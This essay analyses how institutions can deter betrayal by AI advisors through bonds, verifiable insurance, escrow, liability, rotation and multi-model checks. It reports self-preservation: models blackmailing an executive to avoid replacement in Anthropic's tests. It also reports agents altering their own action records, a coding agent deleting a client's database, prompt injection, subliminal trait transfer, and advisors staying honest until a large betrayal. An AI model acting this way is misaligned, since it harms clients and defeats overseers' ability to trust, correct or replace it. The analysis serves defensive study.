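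A deposit could even encourage theft if it cost the agent as much as it earns. Suppose an agent charges 6% of the money it handles each period, could steal half of that money, and would lose all future business if it did. At a discount factor of 0.9, its fees are worth 60% of the money it handles, more than the 50% it could steal, so it stays honest without a deposit. If clients require a 40% deposit and locked-up money costs the agent 15% per period, the deposit costs 6% per period and uses up the entire fee. Honest work then earns the agent nothing, while theft still brings in 10% after it forfeits the deposit.

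If posting a deposit costs more than the fee, honest agents might leave the market to those planning to steal. Gatta and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for later research, because their model assumes that the deposit never costs that much. Under that assumption, and when reputations barely change, raising the deposit never creates new situations in which theft is profitable. Clients could avoid driving out honest agents by paying interest on the deposit, or by accepting assets that the agent has little other use for.

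### Promises that a computer can check

Before anyone can take an agent's deposit, the client needs a way to establish that the agent misbehaved. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for some kinds of misconduct. Although it is called insurance, it works more like a bond, because the provider puts up the money.

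The provider first writes a promise as a rule that a computer can check, such as "send email only to people on this list", and sets a payment for breaking it. It then puts a reserve in escrow, where a program on a blockchain, rather than either party, controls the money until certain conditions are met. The program also stores a digital fingerprint of the promise, so the provider cannot rewrite it unnoticed. In one example, the reserve is ten times the payment, so after ten successful claims the next client would have to wait for the provider to add money.

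While the agent works, the provider's software records each action it takes through another program, such as sending an email or making a payment. After every action, the software signs a fingerprint of the record so far and sends it to the client. If anyone alters the record later, it will no longer match the fingerprint. Agents sometimes tamper with evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation found that the agents had altered the results of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

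A client who suspects a broken promise files a claim and posts a small bond. The provider then has three days to send its records to an independent verifier, who compares them with the fingerprints and applies the rule. Nobody has to prove what the agent intended. If the agent broke the promise, or if the records are missing or altered, the client gets the payment and the bond back. Otherwise, the provider gets the client's bond. Recording a session costs less than a cent in blockchain fees.

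#### How much misconduct the system catches

Hua and colleagues tested the system on three standard collections of agent tasks. It detected a broken rule in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6%. When they changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in machine-readable form, the figure rose to 79.8%. The system wrongly reported a broken rule in 6.7% of the runs without one, or 7.4% with these records.

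Results varied widely around these averages. In one collection, attackers hid instructions in material that the agents read, and the system caught 93% of the successful attacks. But the researchers had written some of the rules for particular attacks, including one that banned messages containing a specific malicious link. A real provider would have to write its rules without knowing what the attacker would try. In simulated airline and retail customer service, the system caught only 18% of the runs with violations, or 60% when it had better records.

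Many of the errors came from information that appeared only in conversation. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address. The system reported a violation because the address was not on the approved list. The labels for two of the three collections were also imperfect. They came from a vote by three AI models on whether each run broke a rule, and the result matched human judgment on 51 of the 60 runs that people checked.

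These rates can help a provider decide how much to promise. Suppose a provider could gain $100,000 by having its agent break a rule, and the client would always file a claim. To outweigh the gain, the promised payment must be at least $157,000 with a 63.6% detection rate, or about $559,000 with the 18% rate from customer service.

False alarms make large payments expensive for honest providers. If the payment is $157,000 and 6.7% of blameless sessions look like violations, a client could file a claim after every session and collect an average of about $10,500 each time. The client's own bond would have to exceed roughly $11,300 to make this unprofitable. But a bond of that size could deter cheated clients who are not sure they can prove their claims.

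The system also depends on the provider to install the recording software correctly. A dishonest provider could find a reliable way to make its own agent break a promise, pose as a client and claim the whole reserve. Clients can check the reserve before a session, but the provider could still empty it before they file a claim.

#### Why good advice is harder to guarantee

A bad recommendation may not break any rule that a computer can check. If the fund's advisor reads a company's accounts and recommends buying the company at twice its real value, the record will show that the advisor opened the right files and wrote a report. Hua and colleagues limit their system to objective rules for this reason.

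*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) applies a similar limit to a proposed market for AI agents. Agents could earn money only from tasks whose requirements a computer can verify, which would exclude strategic reasoning without a clear objective. Much of the advice institutions pay for would probably fall outside that market.

The fund could still ask the provider for narrower promises that would make a betrayal harder. The provider might promise that the model will open the audited accounts before recommending an investment, or that the fund will get the same version of the model throughout the contract. Baxi suggests identifying each agent partly by a digital fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that any change to them would be detectable.

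Each of these promises rules out one method of betrayal, but an advisor could keep all of them and still slant its conclusions. If the fund checks those conclusions less carefully because the advisor has never broken a promise, the fund may end up less protected than before.

### Escrow and outside insurance

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a broader scheme that covers failures as well as broken rules. For work such as writing a report, the client puts the fee in escrow, and the agent's provider receives it only after an evaluator accepts the result. If the agent needs to handle the client's money, the client can also buy protection from an underwriter, a company that agrees to cover the loss for a premium. The underwriter may require the provider to post collateral, which the provider loses if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

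In one example, a user named Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. Andy puts a $2 fee in escrow and pays a 20-cent premium, and the provider posts $1 as collateral. If the provider refuses to post the collateral, Andy can cancel or go ahead at his own risk.

Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the underwriting in a simulation of 5,000 transactions in which agents failed about 15% of the time on average. When the premium just matched expected losses, offering protection cut users' average losses by 61% but left the underwriter insolvent. A 10% markup made it solvent. Doubling the premium reduced the share of users who bought protection from about 45% to 13%, and users' average losses then fell by only 24%. The researchers chose these settings to test the design, not to match real failure rates.

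The simulation provides little evidence about deterrence, because each agent had a fixed chance of failing regardless of its collateral. Collateral prevented some failures only because providers that refused to post it sometimes lost the job. An agent choosing when to betray its client would behave differently.

As with a surety's investigation, a clean record would also help the advisor, because the underwriter asks for less collateral from agents it considers safe. Suppose the underwriter puts the chance of failure at 1% after fifteen years of good advice. Under one of the simulation's settings, the advisor would have to post 13% of the money at risk, while an agent with a 40% chance of failure would have to post 88%. For a $20 million decision, the advisor would post $2.6 million. If it betrayed the fund, it would lose that collateral and $9 million in future fees, but would still gain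 $8.4 million overall.

Escrow has a more basic problem with advice. An evaluator can check within minutes whether Andy received his Canadian dollars, but the fund may not know for years whether an investment was sound. If the fund releases the fee when the report arrives, escrow protects it only against a report that is missing or obviously bad.

### What AI companies' contracts offer

Most clients of AI companies have had much less protection than these proposals would give them. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. They also describe a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a client's database. Replit's chief executive publicly promised the client a refund, but only as a matter of goodwill.

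If the fund paid $1 million a year under such a contract, it could normally recover no more than $1 million of a $20 million loss. The provider would also lose $9 million in future fees if the fund left, so it would have $10 million at stake in all. That is too little to outweigh a $20 million gain or to justify the $600,000 of testing in the earlier example, which would save the provider only $400,000.

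The low price of AI advice makes a cap based on fees much weaker. Suppose a model gives the same advice as the human advisor for $20,000 a year. Future fees are then worth $180,000 and the cap adds only $20,000, so the provider has $200,000 at stake. That is 1% of the $20 million the decision is still worth to someone who wants to corrupt it. To deter a $20 million betrayal, the fund would need a bond of about $19.8 million. Few providers would post a bond nearly a thousand times the annual fee.

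Legislators could make providers pay for harm whatever their contracts say. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was not careless, and for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Punitive damages could make up for unproven betrayals. If clients can prove only one betrayal in four, a court would have to award $80 million to deter a $20 million betrayal through damages alone.

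Under strict liability, the fund would not have to prove that the provider was careless, but it would still have to prove that the advice was defective rather than unlucky. Salib and Goldstein expect laws aimed at people and companies to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. Until then, a provider can test, retrain or withdraw its model, and liability gives it a reason to do so.

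## Can an institution replace an AI advisor, or limit its reliance on one?

Rotating advisors and capping reliance on them don't require an AI model to own anything, so they avoid the main difficulty of making one post a bond. But rotation depends on the institution being able to tell when it has a new advisor, which is not so obvious with AI models.

### What counts as a new advisor

The smallest change the fund can make is to start a fresh conversation. The model then no longer sees the earlier conversation, but it runs on the same weights and will tend to give the same advice for the same reasons. If the model keeps notes between conversations, the fund can also erase those. Erasing them removes any plan the model wrote down for itself and any instructions an attacker hid there. It doesn't help if the model learned during training to give bad advice when the stakes are very high, because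 that behavior is stored in the weights.

A fresh copy of the same model is also a poor auditor of the copy it replaces, because it may accept the same slanted reasoning. In the rotation example, a successor's audit cut the bond from $12.5 million to $6.9 million. If the successor accepts the slanted reasoning, the fund still needs the full $12.5 million.

Rotation limits the damage a human advisor can do mainly because people are slow to trust a newcomer. But the fund's staff will probably trust a new copy of an AI advisor as much as they trusted earlier copies, since it has the same name and manner.

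A new version from the same provider is partly a new advisor, because its weights differ and, as Affonso's games showed, it may cooperate much more or much less than the previous version. A model from another provider is the clearest case of replacement, although it may still share many of the first model's errors.

### Traits that pass through training data

Providers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", which started as the same model, on those numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

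In a more worrying version, the researchers made the teacher broadly harmful by training it to write insecure code. They kept only its number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

The effect depends on a common starting point. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student models start with the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher. The traits generally did not transfer between unrelated models.

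Later tests gave mixed results on how robust the effect is. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to ordinary written answers, and the bias then passed between unrelated models and survived paraphrasing.

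In these experiments, models passed on simple preferences and general bad behavior. Nobody has shown that a model can pass on a strategy as specific as honesty on small decisions and betrayal on large ones. Still, the fund should ask a provider whether a new version was built from the same base model as the old one, and whether it was trained on the old one's output. If both are true, the fund should not count switching to the new version as a rotation, or use the new version to audit the old one's advice.

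### Does a model behave worse when it expects to be replaced?

People become less reliable when they know their role will soon end, because they have less left to lose. Worse, a model facing replacement might try to prevent it.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models respond to the threat of replacement. Sixteen models from several companies were each given control of a fictional company's email system. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a model that had different goals. It also read that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. No model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

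In a similar test for Claude Opus 4's safety report, the model resorted to blackmail 84% of the time even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. Reassuring an AI advisor that its successor will carry on its work may therefore not be enough to keep it from resisting replacement.

The scenario left the model few other ways to protect itself, and some models suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested.

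Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Part of the improvement could come from models recognizing a famous test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two weeks before Haiku 4.5, misbehaved more in some scenarios when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test.

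In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released to the public for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing each model about its preferences before retirement. It did not promise to act on those preferences. One reason it gave was that fear of replacement can lead models to misbehave. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and later gave it a newsletter.

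In the honesty condition, such a promise works differently from a bond because the model cannot lose it by misbehaving. Anthropic will keep a model's weights whether or not it betrayed its clients. The promise may give a model less reason to resist retirement, but it doesn't give the model any more reason to be honest on its last day.

A simpler precaution is to keep the replacement date out of anything the model can read. This is hard if the model has access to email, as the one in Anthropic's experiment did. Drawing the date by lot, as with human advisors, would at least leave no fixed date for the model to find.

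### Users who want their old advisor back

An institution that replaces an AI advisor may also have to overcome resistance from its own staff, much as OpenAI met resistance from users when it retired GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, many under the slogan "#keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It announced a second retirement in late January 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and removed the model on February 13 despite more protests and petitions.

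Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest and found two kinds of attachment. Some people had built their work around the model, while others saw it as a companion. The lack of choice angered both groups and turned many private complaints into a collective campaign about users' rights.

GPT-4o had a reputation for warmth, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made it flatter users too much. People may defend an advisor for qualities that have little to do with whether its advice is good. An advisor preparing to exploit its reputation would benefit from having users who object to its replacement.

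A pension fund's analysts are less likely than ChatGPT's most devoted users to grieve when a model is retired, but they will have written prompts for it and learned how it behaves. They will also have a reasonable argument for keeping it, since its record may be excellent. The fund should therefore set its rotation schedule before anyone prefers a particular model. It also has to allow for providers retiring models on their own schedules, sometimes just after a client has finished testing one.

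### People trust an AI advisor from the start

Reliance caps would matter less if people adjusted their trust to the quality of the advice they received. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether they do. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The researchers had told the advisor, usually an AI model, which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

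In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, an AI advisor that had been right every time persuaded 95% of them to switch, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same discussions but didn't learn the answers. The advisor that had always been right then persuaded 90%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

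The fifth question in those experiments was one the student felt unsure about. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI model instead argued against the correct answer each student was most confident of, with confidence averaging 95%. Among students who learned the correct answers as they went along, the advisor with a perfect record talked 67% out of their answer, while the advisor that had always been wrong talked 21% out of theirs. Among students who weren't told the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

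An advisor that tells the truth four times and then argues for a falsehood is milking its reputation on a small scale. Such an advisor persuaded 67% of students who could check its record, compared with 38% of those who could not. Feedback helped students distrust an advisor that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to one that had been right until the last question. An institution that carefully scores its AI advisor's past recommendations could make the same mistake if it uses those scores to decide how much to trust the next recommendation.

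In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online discussed the questions with either an AI model or another participant, and all learned the correct answers. On the last question, the AI model succeeded 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisors often explained correct answers badly, so participants may have given them less credit for being right.

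The fourth experiment also weakens the case for rotating AI advisors. When the AI advisor first disagreed with someone, before it had any record, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human advisor. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI models mostly starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. If so, a replacement AI advisor will not face the early caution that limits what a new human advisor can take.

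Even people who noticed that the advisor was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. In the first experiment, students who had received only wrong answers rated "made errors" 5.7 out of 7 and "intentionally instructed" to mislead 5.9. An institution whose staff treat every bad answer as a glitch is unlikely to detect deception, however many errors they find.

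The participants were mostly students, earned nothing extra for correct answers, and talked to the advisor for a few minutes in a single session. A committee investing $20 million would presumably take more care. But the participants got their answers within minutes, while the fund may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound.

### How many users have to check?

Users can still discipline a provider if enough of them keep checking. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modeled populations of users and AI developers in which everyone tends to copy whoever is doing well. Developers offer either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. Some users always adopt the system and never check it, some never adopt it, and others check and stop using it if they find it unsafe. One type checks every time until the developer has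 behaved well for a while, then only occasionally.

An example with invented numbers shows how these users affect one another. Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its system, safety costs 3 per use, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 1 per use. From users who never check, a safe developer earns 7 a round and an unsafe one earns 9. From users who check, an unsafe developer earns 9 in the first round and nothing after they leave, an average of 0.9 over ten rounds. A safe developer therefore earns more overall as long as at least a quarter of users check. Users who don't check benefit from the checking that others do, so checking tends to decline, and once it falls below a quarter, unsafe developers earn more. If the penalty is higher than the cost of safety, a developer earns more by being safe even with users who never check.

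Bashir and colleagues found that systems end up both safe and widely used only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. But each developer in their model is either always safe or always unsafe, so the model omits the kind the fund has most reason to fear, which stays safe until users stop checking and then becomes unsafe.

### Betraying a thousand clients at once

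With no bond and certain detection, the fund's cap is $9 million, the present value of the fees its advisor would lose. An AI provider with 1,000 such clients has future fees worth $9 billion and would hardly risk them to take $20 million from one client, so each fund may think it can safely relax its cap.

That reasoning fails if the provider, or a model with aims of its own, betrays every client on the same day. If all 1,000 funds let it decide matters worth $20 million, it could take $20 billion and lose $9 billion. Every fund relies on the same reputation for protection, but the provider can lose that reputation only once. If every fund sets a cap of $9 million, the provider can take no more than it would lose. If only half do and the rest allow $20 million, it could take $14.5 billion, which is again more than it would lose. A careful fund can therefore be betrayed because other funds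 were careless, although its own cap still limits its loss to $9 million.

Caps on individual clients also don't limit what an advisor can gain by moving many clients together. Suppose a model recommends that each of 1,000 funds buy $5 million of shares in the same company. Each fund takes little risk, but together they place $5 billion in orders, and anyone who bought the shares beforehand can sell at a large profit. A model could also gain influence, rather than money, by nudging a thousand institutions toward the same policy.

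Betraying many clients does make exposure more likely. If 1,000 funds check their advice independently, and each has only a 1% chance of noticing that it was slanted, about ten would be expected to notice, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99%. But each fund would see only one odd recommendation and would probably take it for an error, and if all the funds act on the same day, the first warning comes too late. Funds could improve their chances by reporting suspicious advice to a common regulator, as airlines report near misses, and by making their largest decisions at different times of year.

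Only a regulator can see the total amount of money that firms move on the advice of a single model. Banking regulators already make a bank treat connected borrowers as a single borrower, and a financial regulator could similarly ask firms how much they moved on that model's advice last quarter.

### Governments as clients

Governments have become clients of the same few providers. The UK government has built Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations, and first tried it on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French model Le Chat for a second opinion, and drew criticism for it. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies at $1 for the first year.

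Based on fees alone, a client that pays $1 a year should rely on its advisor only for decisions worth up to $9. The companies plainly expected larger contracts later and had other customers to lose, so the real limit was higher. But an introductory price encourages an agency to build its work around a model before it has thought about how it would stop using it.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 told US federal agencies that buy AI to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor, for example through contracts that let them take their data and customized models elsewhere and require the vendor to help with the move. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to let customers switch to a competitor, and it bans switching fees from January 2027.

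The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most investment firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier too much. It must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier. European supervisors can inspect suppliers that much of the financial system depends on, and can fine those that don't cooperate up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The first 19 such suppliers, named in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

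The UK passed a similar law in 2023. A committee of MPs complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers in the year since the detailed rules took effect.

None of these rules sets a number like the 25% limit on a bank's exposure to one borrower. They also deal mainly with suppliers that fail, get hacked or raise their prices. A model that is always available and gives slanted advice twice a year would satisfy nearly all of them. Their most useful requirement for this purpose is the tested plan for leaving, because an advisor risks losing future fees only if the client can leave.

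### The Pentagon's departure from Claude

The US military's break with Anthropic shows what dropping an AI provider can involve. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days in February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

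The dispute began over limits that Anthropic had stated openly, not over dishonest advice. In court, however, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Two of the three appeals judges seemed sympathetic at the hearing in May. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government) quotes one worrying that the model is "still unpredictable" and the other calling it "a fundamental black box". On September 25, those two judges upheld the supply chain risk designation, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The third judge dissented.

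By contrast, a federal court in California held that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. It noted that the government had kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately afterward, which is inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

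Whichever court is right about the motive, the worry is reasonable for any client, because a provider can change a model's training or instructions and the client may be unable to tell. A client gains little by switching to another provider with the same kind of influence over its model unless it also gets better ways to check for such changes.

The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude than the 180 days the order allowed, which ended at the start of September. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way. The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, seven months after the order. Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence that had included Claude, had to move to other models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas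 de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, and reported that the Pentagon had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the meantime. Defense startups were also suddenly getting calls from generals and investors, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

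For those seven months, the military kept using a supplier that it had called a security risk and told to leave. Anthropic pointed out in court that the government was requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. A provider in that position has little future business with that client to lose, though Anthropic could still lose its other customers.

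A slow exit also weakens the threat of dismissal in ordinary times. If the fund had to keep paying its advisor for the two years it needed to replace it, the advisor would lose only the fees from the third year on. Those fees are worth about $7.3 million today instead of $9 million, so the fund's cap should fall by about $1.7 million. If the fund could not manage without the advisor, the possible loss of fees would not deter the advisor.

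The best reason to rotate AI advisors may be that it shows both the institution and its provider that the institution can switch models. A fund that changes models every two years gets this benefit even if the new model is no more honest than the old one.

### Limits that an institution can check

An institution can measure an AI advisor's influence if its staff record their own judgment before they consult it. Suppose the fund's analysts study the original documents without AI and record that it should put $30 million into property. The model then recommends $80 million. A rule could prevent the model's advice from moving a decision by more than $10 million unless a second team that has not seen the advice supports a larger change. If the model were steering money toward a hidden 5% commission, the rule would cut what it could gain from this decision from $2.5 million to $500,000. Twenty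 such decisions a year would still be worth $10 million, more than the $9 million in future fees, so the fund also needs a limit on the total.

There is some evidence that it matters whether people make their own judgment before or after they see an AI's advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to about 20%. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often under designs that made them think for themselves, such as having them decide before they saw the suggestion, but that participants liked the most effective designs least.

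But forming a judgment first is not enough on its own. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone gave an answer and a confidence rating before hearing from the advisor, and many still abandoned answers they had been sure of. The recorded judgment protects the fund only if a rule gives it weight in the final decision. The record also lets the board measure how often, and by how much, the staff changed their minds after consulting the model. If they end up with the model's figure nine times in ten, the model is making the decisions, whatever its official role.

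Staff can cheat by asking a model on their own phones before writing down their supposedly independent view. The fund can compare the time of each recorded judgment with its own AI system's logs, though this won't catch staff who use a private account. It could also pick a few large decisions at random each year and have a team make them in a room without outside connections. If those decisions look very different from the usual ones, the fund should find out why.

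Such exercises would also keep people in practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of procedures before the introduction and 22% afterward. Other things changed at the clinics too, so the AI may not explain the whole decline. If analysts lose their skills in the same way, the fund's cap will gradually become useless, because it depends on comparing the model's advice with their judgment, which will no longer be very reliable.

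## Are AI advisors from different companies independent enough to check one another?

If analysts lose the skill to question an AI advisor, the fund could ask a second model from another company to check its advice. At the $20,000 a year assumed earlier for AI advice, the second model would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing $20 million on one decision that year by a tenth of a percentage point. But the fund might take the two models' agreement as strong evidence when both have made the same mistake or been corrupted by the same flaw.

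### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An institution that buys the two most accurate models is therefore likely to get two that make many of the same mistakes.

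Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models forecast 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and an unspecified version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effectively independent advisors, the three count as about 1.2 advisors, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.3. Spiro quotes a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, at which three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5.

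This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each model's forecast is compared with the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of all events happen, two forecasters who independently pick random probabilities between 30% and 70% will have errors with a correlation of about 0.95. The human figures also come from a 2014 paper, not from these 568 questions. But all three models did share a bias toward overestimating how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

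Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided the forecasting problem by scoring each answer as right or wrong. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Kohli used the answers of 100 people for each pair as the standard. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent advisors. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent advisors of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The equivalent count for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the set of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available models counted as 3.5, and that varying the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

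Newer models from different companies also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared grades that GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave to essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies with those from Jev, a cheaper model built for such decisions. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the other three gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The same companies' more expensive models repeated those errors too. Some of these may not be real errors, because the grades were checked against human ratings, and the raters may have followed conventions that the models weren't given.

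The evidence closest to the fund's own work is *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, it was a unanimous "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after a fall. Models that give the same recommendation are right or wrong together, so the three counted as 1.03 independent advisors. A fund that consulted all three about these stocks would have learned almost nothing from the second and third. Their unanimous "buy" was right only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose anyway. The study covered one market over nine months, and most of the stocks were in technology, so models might disagree more about other investments.

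### Why a vote can lose to the best model

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted the correct answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

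Part of the loss comes from giving an equal vote to the group's much weaker models, two of which scored only 58%. Models of similar ability gave more similar answers than models from the same company did. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 67 models from 21 companies. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), so no vote could have given the right answer on those problems. Chen proved that the correlation between pairs of models is not enough to determine how often all of them are wrong together.

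The fund has to count how often its own voting rule would have failed, as well as measuring the correlation between the advisors' errors, because the same pairwise correlation can lead to different numbers of bad decisions. Suppose each of three advisors is wrong about 10 investments in 100, and each pair is wrong together about 5, which gives a pairwise correlation of 0.44. All three might be wrong about the same 5 investments, with each making 5 other mistakes alone. The fund would then make 5 bad decisions whether it required all three to approve or followed the majority. Alternatively, each pair might share a different 5 mistakes, so that all three are never wrong at once. Requiring all three to approve would then lead to no bad decisions, but following the majority would lead to 15, which is more than the 10 from relying on one advisor.

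Whether models fail on the same questions also depends on the kind of question. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but without the answer options, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Asking an advisor what a company is worth is much more like the test without options.

Across all possible groups of three models from a pool of 15, a majority vote on hard questions scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member. But when Chen used models of similar accuracy, combining different ones beat asking the best model repeatedly by about 2.7 points. A fund should therefore choose a second model that is about as accurate as its first, and expect a modest benefit.

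Choosing a more accurate model may help more than choosing a more unusual one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 openly available models by reading their judgments of true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But it only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly under another method of reading the judgments.

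Their formula shows why the benefit is small. If two advisors each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, then 4.2% of false claims get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 3.3%, while halving each advisor's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

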